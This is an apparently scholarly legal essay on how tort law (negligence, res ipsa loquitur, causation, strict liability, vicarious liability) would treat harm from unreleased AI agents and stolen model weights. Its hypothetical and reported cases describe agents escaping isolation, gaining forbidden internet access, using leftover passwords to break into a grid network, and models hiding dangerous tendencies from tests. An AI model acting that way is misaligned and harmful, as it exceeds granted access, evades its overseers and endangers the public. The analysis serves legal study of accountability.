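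The family could therefore win even if no developer in the country checked its agents' passwords. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, praises general legal rules because they can handle new technology in this way, without a new statute each time. The disadvantage is that a developer may learn what the law required only after an accident.

Industry practice is also hard to establish when only a few companies train the most powerful models and they do much of the work in private. OpenAI and Anthropic provided some evidence of it after the incidents of 2026, when they published accounts describing new monitoring and stricter isolation. A developer that runs similar tests without these measures now has to explain why. But a victim of those incidents generally couldn't use the new measures to prove that OpenAI or Anthropic had been careless. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars this use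 of a defendant's later safety improvements, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. If the company denied that a precaution was feasible, the victim could still use the improvements to show that it was.

Under present law, one competitor's use of a precaution is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would face penalties for omitting a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly caused the harm.

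The published safety framework in which a developer explains how it will assess and control dangerous models is another benchmark. Suppose the developer promised in its framework that staff would review every password an internal agent can use, and nobody reviewed this agent's passwords. Courts generally let jurors consider a company's breach of its own rules but don't treat it as conclusive proof of negligence. The promise suggests that the developer knew about the risk and thought the precaution practical. If breaking it automatically proved negligence, developers would have a reason to promise very little, although some states now require them to publish frameworks.

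A developer that kept every promise in its safety framework could still be negligent, because the framework itself may be too weak. In 2024 Anthropic proposed to California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and this materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that the same letter called AI safety "a nascent field" in which best practices are still a subject of research, which leaves a court without established standards to measure a developer against.

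Older standards from computer security are more settled. Any competent security expert could testify that an agent that didn't need the grid's password should not have had it. The family's case will be much stronger if it rests on these standards rather than on a disputed technique for testing an agent's motives.

Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma, both cited by Ramakrishnan, would judge AI developers by a malpractice standard, as courts judge doctors. In most malpractice suits, a doctor who followed the accepted practice of her profession wins, even if a jury might have preferred more care. For most other defendants, following custom is only evidence of reasonable care under *The T.J. Hooper*. A malpractice standard would let people who understand AI set the rules and give developers fairer notice of what courts expect. According to Herbosch, courts generally hold professionals to a high standard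 but have hesitated to treat programmers as professionals.

The model has a serious weakness when applied to non-product accidents. Medicine has licences, long training and many independent practitioners, and the profession exists to serve the patients its members might injure. AI is developed by a handful of competing companies, and the people an escaped agent injures are not their customers. If all of these companies gave their agents too much access, a standard based on their practice would excuse them all. The model would work better if an independent body wrote the standards.

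### Whether the activity itself was careless

The discussion of precautions so far has assumed that the developer is allowed to run the agent. Weil believes courts will seldom question that assumption. He writes that if he hits someone with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects judges to treat AI the same way and not to question the decision to train and deploy a powerful system that nobody understands well.

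This would matter most for a developer that has done everything its competitors do. Weil thinks such a company would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that their safeguards were unlikely to work. The responsible choice might have been to wait until the science improved, but a court that looks only at precautions would not consider that option. Weil therefore prefers strict liability.

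Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes find it careless to engage in an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground lost her claim because the risk was very small, but Lord Reid added that people should not play cricket in a place where they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

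Ramakrishnan also doubts that the driving example carries over to AI. Nearly everyone accepts the ordinary risks of driving, so judges don't ask whether a car journey was necessary. People have no comparable tolerance for a company that releases a dangerous model because it couldn't work out how to make the model safe. A developer that offered this excuse would invite punitive damages, and he found no case in which a developer had offered it. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

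His examples mostly concern decisions to sell or release something, and a judge might see an agent that manages electricity bills as an ordinary business tool. The family can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the decision more narrowly. They can argue that the developer should not have let this agent act on outside networks without a person's approval, rather than that it should not have used AI. Courts routinely hear claims that a defendant failed to take a precaution.

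Weil's objection is harder to answer if the developer had cancelled the passwords, isolated the agent and monitored it well, and the agent still escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. The family would then have to persuade a jury that the whole project was too dangerous to undertake. Ramakrishnan shows that a judge could let them make that argument, but not that it would often succeed, especially against a company that could point to large benefits from its research.

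### Evidence inside the company

The family knows that the power failed and a ventilator stopped, but not which passwords the agent had, what it did with them or whether anyone saw an alarm. The developer has that information, and in an American lawsuit the family can obtain much of it through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath.

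The family will usually get little discovery unless its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. In federal court, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and it may not be enough to allege that an agent caused the accident and the company must therefore have been careless. A public report on the accident would help a great deal. Without one, the family would need a whistleblower, a government investigation or evidence from the grid operator's computers.

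In discovery, the family may find better records of an AI accident than they would of one caused by a person. The agent's transcript can contain every command it issued and the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. In the incidents of 2026, this reasoning often showed plainly what the models were trying to do. The family would also want the staff's messages about any alarms, the results of earlier tests and the list of passwords.

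A victim's proof depends on what the developer chose to record. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that studies its own risks creates evidence its opponents can use. A test that reveals a dangerous tendency can prove that the company knew about it, which may lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. The same records can show that the company was diligent, but a cautious lawyer might still advise it not to study its risks too closely.

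Herbosch would make record-keeping part of reasonable care. He argues that a developer without performance logs will struggle to show that it was diligent, especially if other evidence suggests that it wasn't. However, the victim has the burden of proof, so missing evidence usually hurts the victim first, which weakens the pressure on developers to keep logs. Courts can penalise a company for destroying records it had a duty to keep, but this penalty doesn't apply if the company never made any. Herbosch's proposal would close this gap by treating the failure to keep logs as careless in itself.

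The family also needs an expert to explain the records to a jury. Ramakrishnan expects competent experts to be scarce, because much of the knowledge is inside the companies being sued. Former employees staff many independent testing organisations, and he supposes that many still own shares in their old employers. The organisations also rely on developers for access to models. An expert on passwords and network security would be easier to find than an expert on why a model pursued its task so aggressively.

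### Accidents that suggest carelessness

Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. Lawyers call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the standard example, a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. She can't know what went wrong, but barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them properly. A jury may therefore find the warehouse's owner liable without hearing exactly what the staff did.

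Courts have stated the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur in more than one way. A traditional version requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Section 17 of the Restatement (Third) instead requires that the accident be of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant. Ramakrishnan prefers the Restatement version for AI, because control does little to distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

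The family in the internal-agent case could easily show control, because only the developer ran the agent. They would have more difficulty showing that agents ordinarily don't escape unless someone was negligent. People have centuries of experience with barrels, but there are only a few well-documented cases of escaped agents. In each of those cases the developer had left out precautions that it later adopted, which helps the family, but a judge could reasonably think the sample too small. The developer would also argue that agents can get around even good security.

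Ramakrishnan proposes to fill this gap with a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If the plaintiff proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find the developer careless without expert testimony or any other evidence of what the developer did wrong. Many states already have a similar rule in products liability, where an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence that a product was defective. His rule would be part of negligence law, so it would also cover models that a developer never sold or distributed.

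He offers two ways to define a malfunction. Courts could find one when a model acts much as a human might and does something that would be a serious wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it. They could also find one when a model violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or other people. The agent that entered the grid operator's network fits both definitions. A person who used someone else's password to switch off a substation would have committed a crime, and the public clearly expects a company's billing software not to cause a blackout.

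The second definition would matter if the grid operator had given the agent permission to adjust the substation and the agent had made a mistake. An honest mistake by a human engineer would probably not be a crime, but the blackout would still violate the public's expectations. Neither definition helps the victims much in the theft case. The stolen model may have done exactly what the thieves told it to do, so the victims would need evidence about how the developer guarded its weights.

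The milder form of the doctrine only allows the jury to infer carelessness. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger form, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Chief Justice Stone explained the difference in a 1941 Supreme Court case about a barge that sank for no known reason. The sinking could suggest that the barge was unfit to sail, but the owner of the lost cargo still had to prove its case on all the evidence, and it lost. If the developer is secretive and the jury can't decide, the family would win only under the stronger form.

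Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by arguing that a model rarely behaves so badly unless its developer either missed a serious risk that proper precautions would have detected or knew about the risk and went ahead. But a developer might also test a model as well as anyone could and never see the tendency. This is uncommon if ordinary care catches most dangerous behaviour. It would become more common if models learned to hide such behaviour from tests, and a malfunction would then be weaker evidence of carelessness. The milder form works better in such cases, because a careful developer can show the jury what precautions it took.

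Another objection is that victims who can win without investigating will investigate less. Lawsuits sometimes expose dangerous practices that regulators and journalists have missed, and the publicity can worry a company more than the damages. Ramakrishnan takes the objection seriously but thinks it unfair to make an injured person pay for an inquiry that mainly benefits others. He also notes that the first chatbot plaintiffs have looked hard for evidence of wrongdoing. The Raine plaintiffs, for example, allege that OpenAI rushed its model to market over the objections of safety staff. Plaintiffs would still have good reason to investigate, because jurors tend to award more money against a company that behaved badly.

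### Whether the careless part caused the harm

Even if the family proves that the developer was careless and that its agent caused the blackout, they must still show that the harm resulted from the part of the developer's conduct that made it careless. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation. For example, a driver with an expired licence who hits a child is not liable merely because he lacked a valid licence, if a licensed driver would have hit her too.

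In *The T.J. Hooper*, there was a simple way to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. According to H2O's *The T.J. Hooper*, a page in an online casebook, the plaintiffs presented evidence that the captains would have turned back if they had heard the weather reports. Proof is nearly as simple for the old password in the internal-agent case. If the transcript shows that the agent used it to enter the network after failing to get in by other routes, the family can say with some confidence that cancelling the password would have kept the power on.

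Inadequate testing is harder to prove as a cause, because the family would have to show that more tests would have revealed the agent's tendency to break into networks and that the developer would then have restricted it. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's argument that this connection may be hard to prove because AI models are too opaque for anyone to trace the path from a missing test to a particular act. Weil sees this as another reason for strict liability. Herbosch writes that even a well-trained model makes some harmful mistakes, so a victim may be unable to tell whether better training would have prevented the one that harmed her.

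Under the ordinary standard of proof, the family has to show only that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the blackout. If isolation cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, it prevents nine out of ten such accidents, which meets the standard. The claim fails if isolation cuts the risk only to 1.9 per cent, because it then prevents just one in twenty.

Between these cases, a developer can be careless year after year without ever being liable. Suppose the $20 million precaution would have cut the risk of a $5 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. It would have prevented $25 million of expected harm, so omitting it is careless under the Hand formula. But it would have prevented only a quarter of the accidents, so each victim would fail to prove that hers was one of them.

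Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that courts have often relaxed rules that would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a company fails to warn about a danger, for instance, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, because she could hardly prove it. Courts also changed the rules for people with cancers caused by asbestos, who often couldn't show which company's asbestos had made them ill.

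*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is particularly useful to the family. Staff at a Navy hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The correct dose might have caused the disease too, so her side had to show that the excess caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

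The same reasoning applies to a developer that skipped its tests. Developers test agents for a tendency to break into networks because an untested agent is more likely to do so, and this agent broke into one. The jury could then find causation without an explanation of how the model works internally. An unrelated failing, such as paying the testing staff late, would not help the family.

Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs. But according to section 28 of the Restatement (Third), many courts are similarly lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear and the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could say a search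 would have saved him, but the appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages.

Some courts have gone further and made the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan also cites, a father and son drowned without witnesses in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this. The California Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that its omission had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have seen what happened. A developer that let an agent run without monitoring or logs would be in much the same position, because those precautions would also have produced evidence of what happened.

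Herbosch suggests borrowing another solution from medical cases. When a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery, some courts award compensation for the lost chance. Similarly, if a precaution the developer failed to take would have prevented a quarter of such accidents, a victim's family might receive a quarter of their damages. Over many accidents, the developer's total payments would match the harm it caused, but courts have mostly confined the idea to malpractice suits.

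Opacity may also be less of an obstacle than Weil fears, because a developer can often rerun a saved copy of the model with different safeguards, whereas a hospital can't repeat a patient's treatment with a different dose. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest how this might work. In them, instructions and software from its coding product made attacks on outside infrastructure much rarer. If the same measures nearly always stopped the agent in the family's case from attacking when it was rerun, the family could argue that those measures would probably have prevented the blackout, without anyone having to explain how the model works.

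An experiment of this kind is reliable only if it closely reproduces the original events, and the developer would own both the model and the equipment. The family would need a court order for access and an independent expert to design the test. They would also need to know which precaution to add. If they had relied on the malfunction alone to prove carelessness, they might not be able to name one, which would also make the reasoning in *Zuchowicz* hard to apply. Ordinary *res ipsa loquitur* avoids this problem because the jury infers both that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the accident. Ramakrishnan's doctrine directly addresses only carelessness, so a court that adopted it would have to decide whether the same inference covers causation.

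## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability would spare the family in the internal-agent case many of these problems of proof. They would still have to show that the agent caused the blackout and that the blackout killed the patient, but not that more care would have kept the power on. But first they would have to persuade a judge that the developer's work is similar enough to blasting and the few other activities the rule already covers.

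### From a flooded mine to two legal tests

The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case about a reservoir. In 1860 contractors building the reservoir for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, found disused mine shafts under the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the courts held him liable. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote in 1866 that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, although Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

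Blackburn's words fit an escaped AI model rather well, but American judges now usually start from one of the American Law Institute's tests. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second), which the Institute published in 1977, lists six factors. The law professor Renee Henson applies them to AI (Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*):

- a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
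- the likelihood that any harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the place is for it
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The judge weighs these factors, and no single one is decisive. Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

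Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a truck carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian without exploding, she has to sue for negligence. Section 20 covers only physical harm, so a shopkeeper who lost only a day's trade in the blackout could not recover under it.

### Training, internal use and storage

A judge could reach a different conclusion about each thing a developer does with an unreleased model. The table applies section 20 to frontier models, the most capable ones.

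| Activity | Does a highly significant risk remain if everyone is careful? | Is the activity uncommon? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Probably not, if the developer isolates the model | Yes |
| Internal deployment | It depends on what the agent can do and reach | It depends on how the judge describes the activity |
| Storing weights | Perhaps, if the likely thieves are very capable | Yes, for weights the developer keeps secret |

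Weil thinks training a frontier model is clearly uncommon because few companies can afford the computing power, and that seems right. A developer might object that chatbots reach a great many homes, and that the Institute's commentary treats electricity wires and gas mains as common, even where a single company runs them, because they reach most homes. But the wires themselves run into people's houses, while training happens in a few data centres.

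He expects the dispute to be about the first condition. A model that only completes text on isolated servers can hurt few outsiders. Training is riskier when the model practises on tasks with tools, as OpenAI's agents were doing when they gained forbidden internet access in May 2026. Isolation would remove much of that risk, so a judge could find that careful training is not highly dangerous. Weil often treats training and deployment as one activity, which adds the dangers of public use. But Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous things such as guns, because the danger comes from buyers' misuse.

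A developer that runs its own agent can't rely on those decisions, because it is the user and has sold nothing. Its better argument is that many ordinary businesses run AI agents on their own computers. The commentary on section 520 contrasts cars, which are common, with tanks, which may be abnormally dangerous on the road because few people drive them and they are hard to control. An agent that manages the developer's electricity bill looks more like a car, while hundreds of unreleased agents attempting hacking tasks with their safeguards off look more like tanks. The factor about place could also matter, because the same test is much more dangerous on a network connected to the internet than on a sealed one.

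In the theft case, a precedent about explosives helps the victims. In 1973, thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage, Alaska, and blew up about 80,000 pounds of explosives to hide what they had taken. The blast damaged buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court upheld strict liability for the damage because it did not consider thieves destroying the evidence of a theft extraordinary enough to excuse those who had stored the explosives.

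Stolen weights are different because they do no harm in storage. The harm depends on what the thief later decides to do with them. Section 20 also covers only risks that remain when everyone takes reasonable care, and a thief who uses a model to kill people is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan cites *Bridges v. Parrish* (2013), in which North Carolina's highest court said that the owner of a dangerous but legal object does not become automatically liable just by possessing it if someone else takes it and commits a crime. The victims' best reply is that a hostile state might defeat any security a private company can afford. If so, keeping the weights of a very dangerous model is risky even when the developer is careful.

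### Risks that care does not remove

*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes the usual explanation for this kind of strict liability. On this view, some activities are reasonable, so negligence law doesn't cover them, but they are so dangerous that the person responsible should pay for the harm anyway. If most AI accidents outside product use happen because someone failed to take precautions, negligence law already covers them. Evidence that developers are careless therefore helps a victim sue for negligence but weakens the argument for strict liability.

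Judge Richard Posner made this argument in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 a railway tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical used in plastics, began to leak in a yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated about 3,000 people, and the railway that ran the yard spent nearly $1 million on decontamination. It sued American Cyanamid, which had loaded the car in Louisiana. The trial judge held the company strictly liable, but the federal appeals court reversed and sent the case back so the railway could pursue its negligence claim.

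Posner explained that the chemical had escaped through a damaged outlet because someone had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, not because it had eaten through the tank. He reasoned that more care would have prevented such a leak, and that the threat of a negligence suit gave companies enough reason to take it. He also doubted that strict liability would usefully change the activity itself, for example by making shippers send chemicals around cities. Railway lines meet in cities, and avoiding all of them would cost too much.

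The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests resembles the damaged outlet. A check would have found it, and nothing about the model made the mistake unavoidable. OpenAI's accident is less similar because its agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, but OpenAI could still have stopped the test after the early alarms. Based on the evidence from 2026, a judge who followed Posner would probably reject strict liability and leave both companies' victims to sue for negligence.

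But that evidence doesn't rule out strict liability. The contractors in *Rylands* were careless too, since they should have sealed the shafts. A blasting company is strictly liable even if it was careless, because blasting would still be dangerous if everyone were careful. Judges have to consider how much risk would remain if developers took every reasonable precaution, and they can't determine that from accidents at companies that didn't. An agent's escape from a well-isolated and closely monitored environment, or a theft that defeated excellent security, would be much better evidence for strict liability.

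### Arguments for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supports strict liability partly because the important choices about design and safety happen inside a few companies, and "victims can't prove what they can't see" (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Posner himself recognised a version of this argument when he distinguished *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). In that case, a trailer of gasoline broke loose from a truck in Washington state, and a teenage driver died when the spilled fuel ignited. The court imposed strict liability partly because the fire had destroyed evidence of what went wrong.

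An AI accident may leave the evidence intact, and discovery lets victims see much of what the company kept. The argument from lost evidence is stronger if the developer recorded little or a thief erased the logs. But strict liability could itself discourage record-keeping. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and offering access through an API, which can log who used the model. If a criminal then uses the model in a cyberattack, victims will find it harder to trace the attack to the model if its weights were published. Under negligence, choosing the riskier form of release without a good reason may count against the developer. Strict liability doesn't depend on the developer's reasons, so the choice would no longer count against it but would still make the attack harder to trace. A company running agents internally could have the same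 reason to keep fewer logs.

Victims would still have to prove causation, and Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might make that harder in unclear cases. Judges tend to be lenient about causation when the plaintiff has shown serious carelessness. He speculates that they might be stricter if carelessness were no longer an issue, and that some victims of badly behaved companies would then lose their cases.

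The economic argument for strict liability is about how much of a dangerous activity people undertake (the "activity level"). As Weil complains, courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether a car journey was worth its danger to other people. A driver who had to pay for every accident would have a reason to ask that before setting out.

Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution with an internal agent, but the agent still has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a $5 billion blackout. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The agent saves the company $6 million a year after the cost of the precautions. Under negligence, the careful developer pays no damages, so it keeps running the agent, and society loses $4 million a year on average. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $10 million a year to save $6 million, so it would turn the agent off.

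Even if Ramakrishnan is right that negligence law can cover the decision to run the agent at all, a jury in this example would have to find the whole project unreasonable, and it would need good estimates of the agent's risks and benefits. Under strict liability, the developer makes those estimates, and it probably has better information than a jury.

All of this depends on a large risk remaining even when companies take reasonable care. The Institute compares frontier AI with blasting and toxic chemicals, which are risky even with safeguards in place. But it makes the comparison under the heading that the public can't trust AI companies to take reasonable care, which is a different claim. If the only problem is that companies are untrustworthy, Posner's answer would be to sue them for negligence.

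Henson relies more on the fact that the creators of AI don't know exactly what their systems are doing. She thinks this makes it very hard to establish foreseeability, which a negligence claim requires. She compares AI with early nuclear power, whose makers also knew it could do enormous harm but didn't fully understand how much. Her proposal covers only some uses of AI, and only injuries to people, land and personal property. She would also drop the factors about common usage and place, and make insurance compulsory.

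Her main example fails to show a risk that remains despite care. In it, a widely used tool for choosing which patients should receive extra medical help favoured White patients over Black ones. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had traced that bias in 2019 to the tool's design, which used the cost of patients' care to measure their need. A different measure greatly reduced the bias. Better testing might have revealed the problem earlier, so the example arguably supports a negligence claim.

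### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, while the developer receives only part of the benefit. Suppose that, in the example of the internal agent, people outside the company gained $8 million a year from the agent's work without paying for it. The total benefit would be $14 million and the expected harm $10 million, so running the agent would be worthwhile. But the developer would turn the agent off, because its own benefit would still be only $6 million.

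Ramakrishnan's own examples concern models that the public uses. In one, people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. The answer helps nearly everyone, but a few people might use it to harm themselves. A developer that has to pay in every such case may train the model to refuse far too often. In another, a model gives a doctor a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. If the developer has to pay however sensible the suggestion was, it may stop offering help with diagnosis. He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones, because people use them for so many things that developers can't foresee all the harm or easily insure against it.

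One reply is that a business that can't pay for the damage it does should close, as an English judge argued in *Powell v Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine. Ramakrishnan doubts that real markets work so neatly, and notes that the cost of liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise the benefits. But a general subsidy wouldn't lead a developer to answer more questions about medicines, since each answer would still expose it to the same claims. Only a payment for particular answers would do that, and Ramakrishnan thinks it would be very hard to administer.

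A legislature might limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan finds the boundary hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify, but he is unsure about one that can only find weaknesses in complicated code, which defenders need as well as attackers. Once many companies have models with such abilities, releasing one to defenders may also be safer than withholding it.

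*Just Strict Liability* contains a possible answer to Ramakrishnan. Once judges treat strict liability as a policy tool, they can classify an activity they favour as ordinarily dangerous, and the negligence rule then subsidises it. In the example above, the victims of the blackout would pay for that subsidy. Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims may go uncompensated so that other people can have useful models. That is easier to defend when the victims also benefit from the models.

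### Whether the objection holds for internal deployment

The objection is much weaker for an agent that manages its developer's electricity bill. People outside the company don't rely on it for medical information or diagnoses. The company keeps most of the savings, while the people who depend on the grid bear much of the risk. Making the developer pay for a blackout would not cause public chatbots to refuse more questions, since the developer could restrict only the internal agent.

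Internal work can still benefit outsiders indirectly. Developers mainly use their models internally to build better ones, which may later help doctors and scientists whose gains far exceed what they pay. Strict liability could slow this research or persuade a developer to give its agents less freedom. But outsiders get these benefits only if the developer releases a later model, and people disagree about whether faster AI research is good for the public. The developer also has a strong commercial reason to do the research even if it must compensate accident victims.

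Ramakrishnan's objection is stronger for safety work. Weil himself calls AI safety research a public good that most developers will underfund even if they expect to pay for the harm their systems cause. A company that tests whether its model can break into computers learns something that may protect everyone, but under strict liability it would bear the whole cost if the model escaped, so it might run fewer tests. The effect could be small, because a company that is also liable for later accidents has a reason to find dangerous tendencies early and can usually reduce the danger by isolating the test.

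A subsidy is also more practical for internal deployment than for chatbot answers, because a government could fund a secure test facility or particular safety experiments without judging millions of conversations. The case for negligence over strict liability in this setting therefore rests less on lost benefits than on Posner's point about care.

The case for holding developers strictly liable for attacks that use stolen model weights is mixed. Such attacks benefit nobody, and liability would encourage better security. But a developer that could not protect its weights from a hostile state might also decide not to train the model, and the public would then lose any benefits of a lawful release.

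### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a bill that any state could adopt. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model caused, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

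The bill defines catastrophic harm by thresholds, and reaching any one of them is enough:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries over twelve months can be added together to reach a threshold, as can property damage. In the hospital case, a hundred fatal doses in a year would therefore qualify, though a single one would not. None of the well-documented incidents of 2026 appears to have reached a threshold.

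The bill would cover general-purpose models capable of harm on this scale, if their developer has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that states could change. It would exempt cloud providers, universities, suppliers of evaluation tools and businesses that only use a model. Developers could not use contracts to make these parties pay. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them. Victims could still sue for negligence.

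The bill would probably cover the internal-agent case. Its declaration about dangerous activities doesn't mention internal use, so a developer could argue that such use is excluded. But the liability clause covers all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model and doesn't require a sale or release. A citywide blackout would very likely count as significant disruption of critical infrastructure, even if only one person died. The state could also apply the law to a developer based elsewhere if a resident suffered the harm or some of it happened in the state. The bill is less clear about whether a shop that lost only business could recover damages.

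The bill would make developers that publish their weights liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years, but it has no such rule for stolen weights. Under the general clause, a developer might therefore be liable for longer, and for less foreseeable harm, after a theft than after a deliberate publication. The developer could argue that the thief caused the harm, and the bill doesn't clearly resolve that dispute. Adding a sentence about theft to the bill would fix the problem.

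The Future of Life Institute's companion proposal, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would bring frontier models under state product liability laws. This change would help the patient's family in the hospital case more than anyone injured by an unreleased model.

### Bills in the states and rulings by the courts

Rhode Island legislators proposed strict liability before the Institute published its bill. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), or H 8052, went to the House Judiciary Committee in February, a year after a similar bill. According to the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which opposes it, H 8052 would make developers of certain models strictly liable for actual harm to people who weren't using those models. The patient in the internal-agent case was not a user, so the patient's family might benefit.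 But the sponsors of the earlier bill had products in mind. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* describes that bill's target as accidental harm that the user never intended, and a bill with that aim would do less for victims of a thief who intended to kill.

TechNet, a technology industry group, also opposed H 8052. Gilrein (2026) wrote on its behalf that the bill would make Rhode Island a "national outlier" and would remove the incentive to invest in safety, because a careful developer would be liable too. The second claim is wrong for any developer that can pay its damages, because precautions that prevent accidents save it money whether or not a court considers them. If the damages would bankrupt the developer anyway, precautions may save it less.

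The Vermont General Assembly's bill *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) would set liability standards for certain AI systems, but its statement of purpose doesn't mention strict liability. In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect developers from some suits over large-scale harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A merely careless developer could then escape liability for a catastrophe, which is nearly the opposite of the Institute's proposal.

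Courts have given developers and victims little guidance. Ramakrishnan's review of the law, completed after the incidents of July 2026 became public, cites no ruling that training, storing or running a frontier model is abnormally dangerous. Until a legislature or a court changes that, the family in the internal-agent case could plead strict liability alongside negligence, but relying on strict liability would be risky.

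## Whether an AI agent's acts count as its developer's

Even without strict liability for dangerous activities, a careful developer might have to pay damages if the law treated its agent's acts as its own. In the internal-agent case, the patient's family could claim that the developer was careless, perhaps because it left an old password in place. They could also claim that the developer itself broke into the grid operator's network, as if an employee had typed the commands. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, the carelessness claim fails, but the break-in claim might still succeed.

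### Why an agent is not an employee

An employer is vicariously liable only for what an employee does in the course of her work. Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others, excludes independent conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. But an employee can break the employer's rules and still be doing her job. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus driver caused an accident by obstructing a rival's bus, even though his employer had told drivers not to obstruct other buses. The company still had to pay, because he was competing for passengers on its behalf. An engineer who shut down a substation to reduce her employer's electricity bill could make the employer liable in the same way.

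This reasoning fails for an AI agent because the agent is not a legal person and has no tort duties, so it commits no tort for which the developer could be liable. The commentary on section 1.04 of the same Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated. When a company's crane drops a load, liability usually depends on whether someone was careless with the crane. If the agent is also treated as an instrument, the family would again rely on a negligence claim.

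### Proposals to treat agents as employees

Several scholars would remove this obstacle by holding developers and users liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Anat Lior, for example, compares AI systems to employees and the people behind them to employers. Mihailis Diamantis has argued that a company should be liable for an algorithm as it is for an employee if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The developer in the internal-agent case meets both conditions, since it runs the agent on its own computers and saves money on electricity. The developer in the theft case meets neither, because the thieves control the stolen copy and use it for their own ends.

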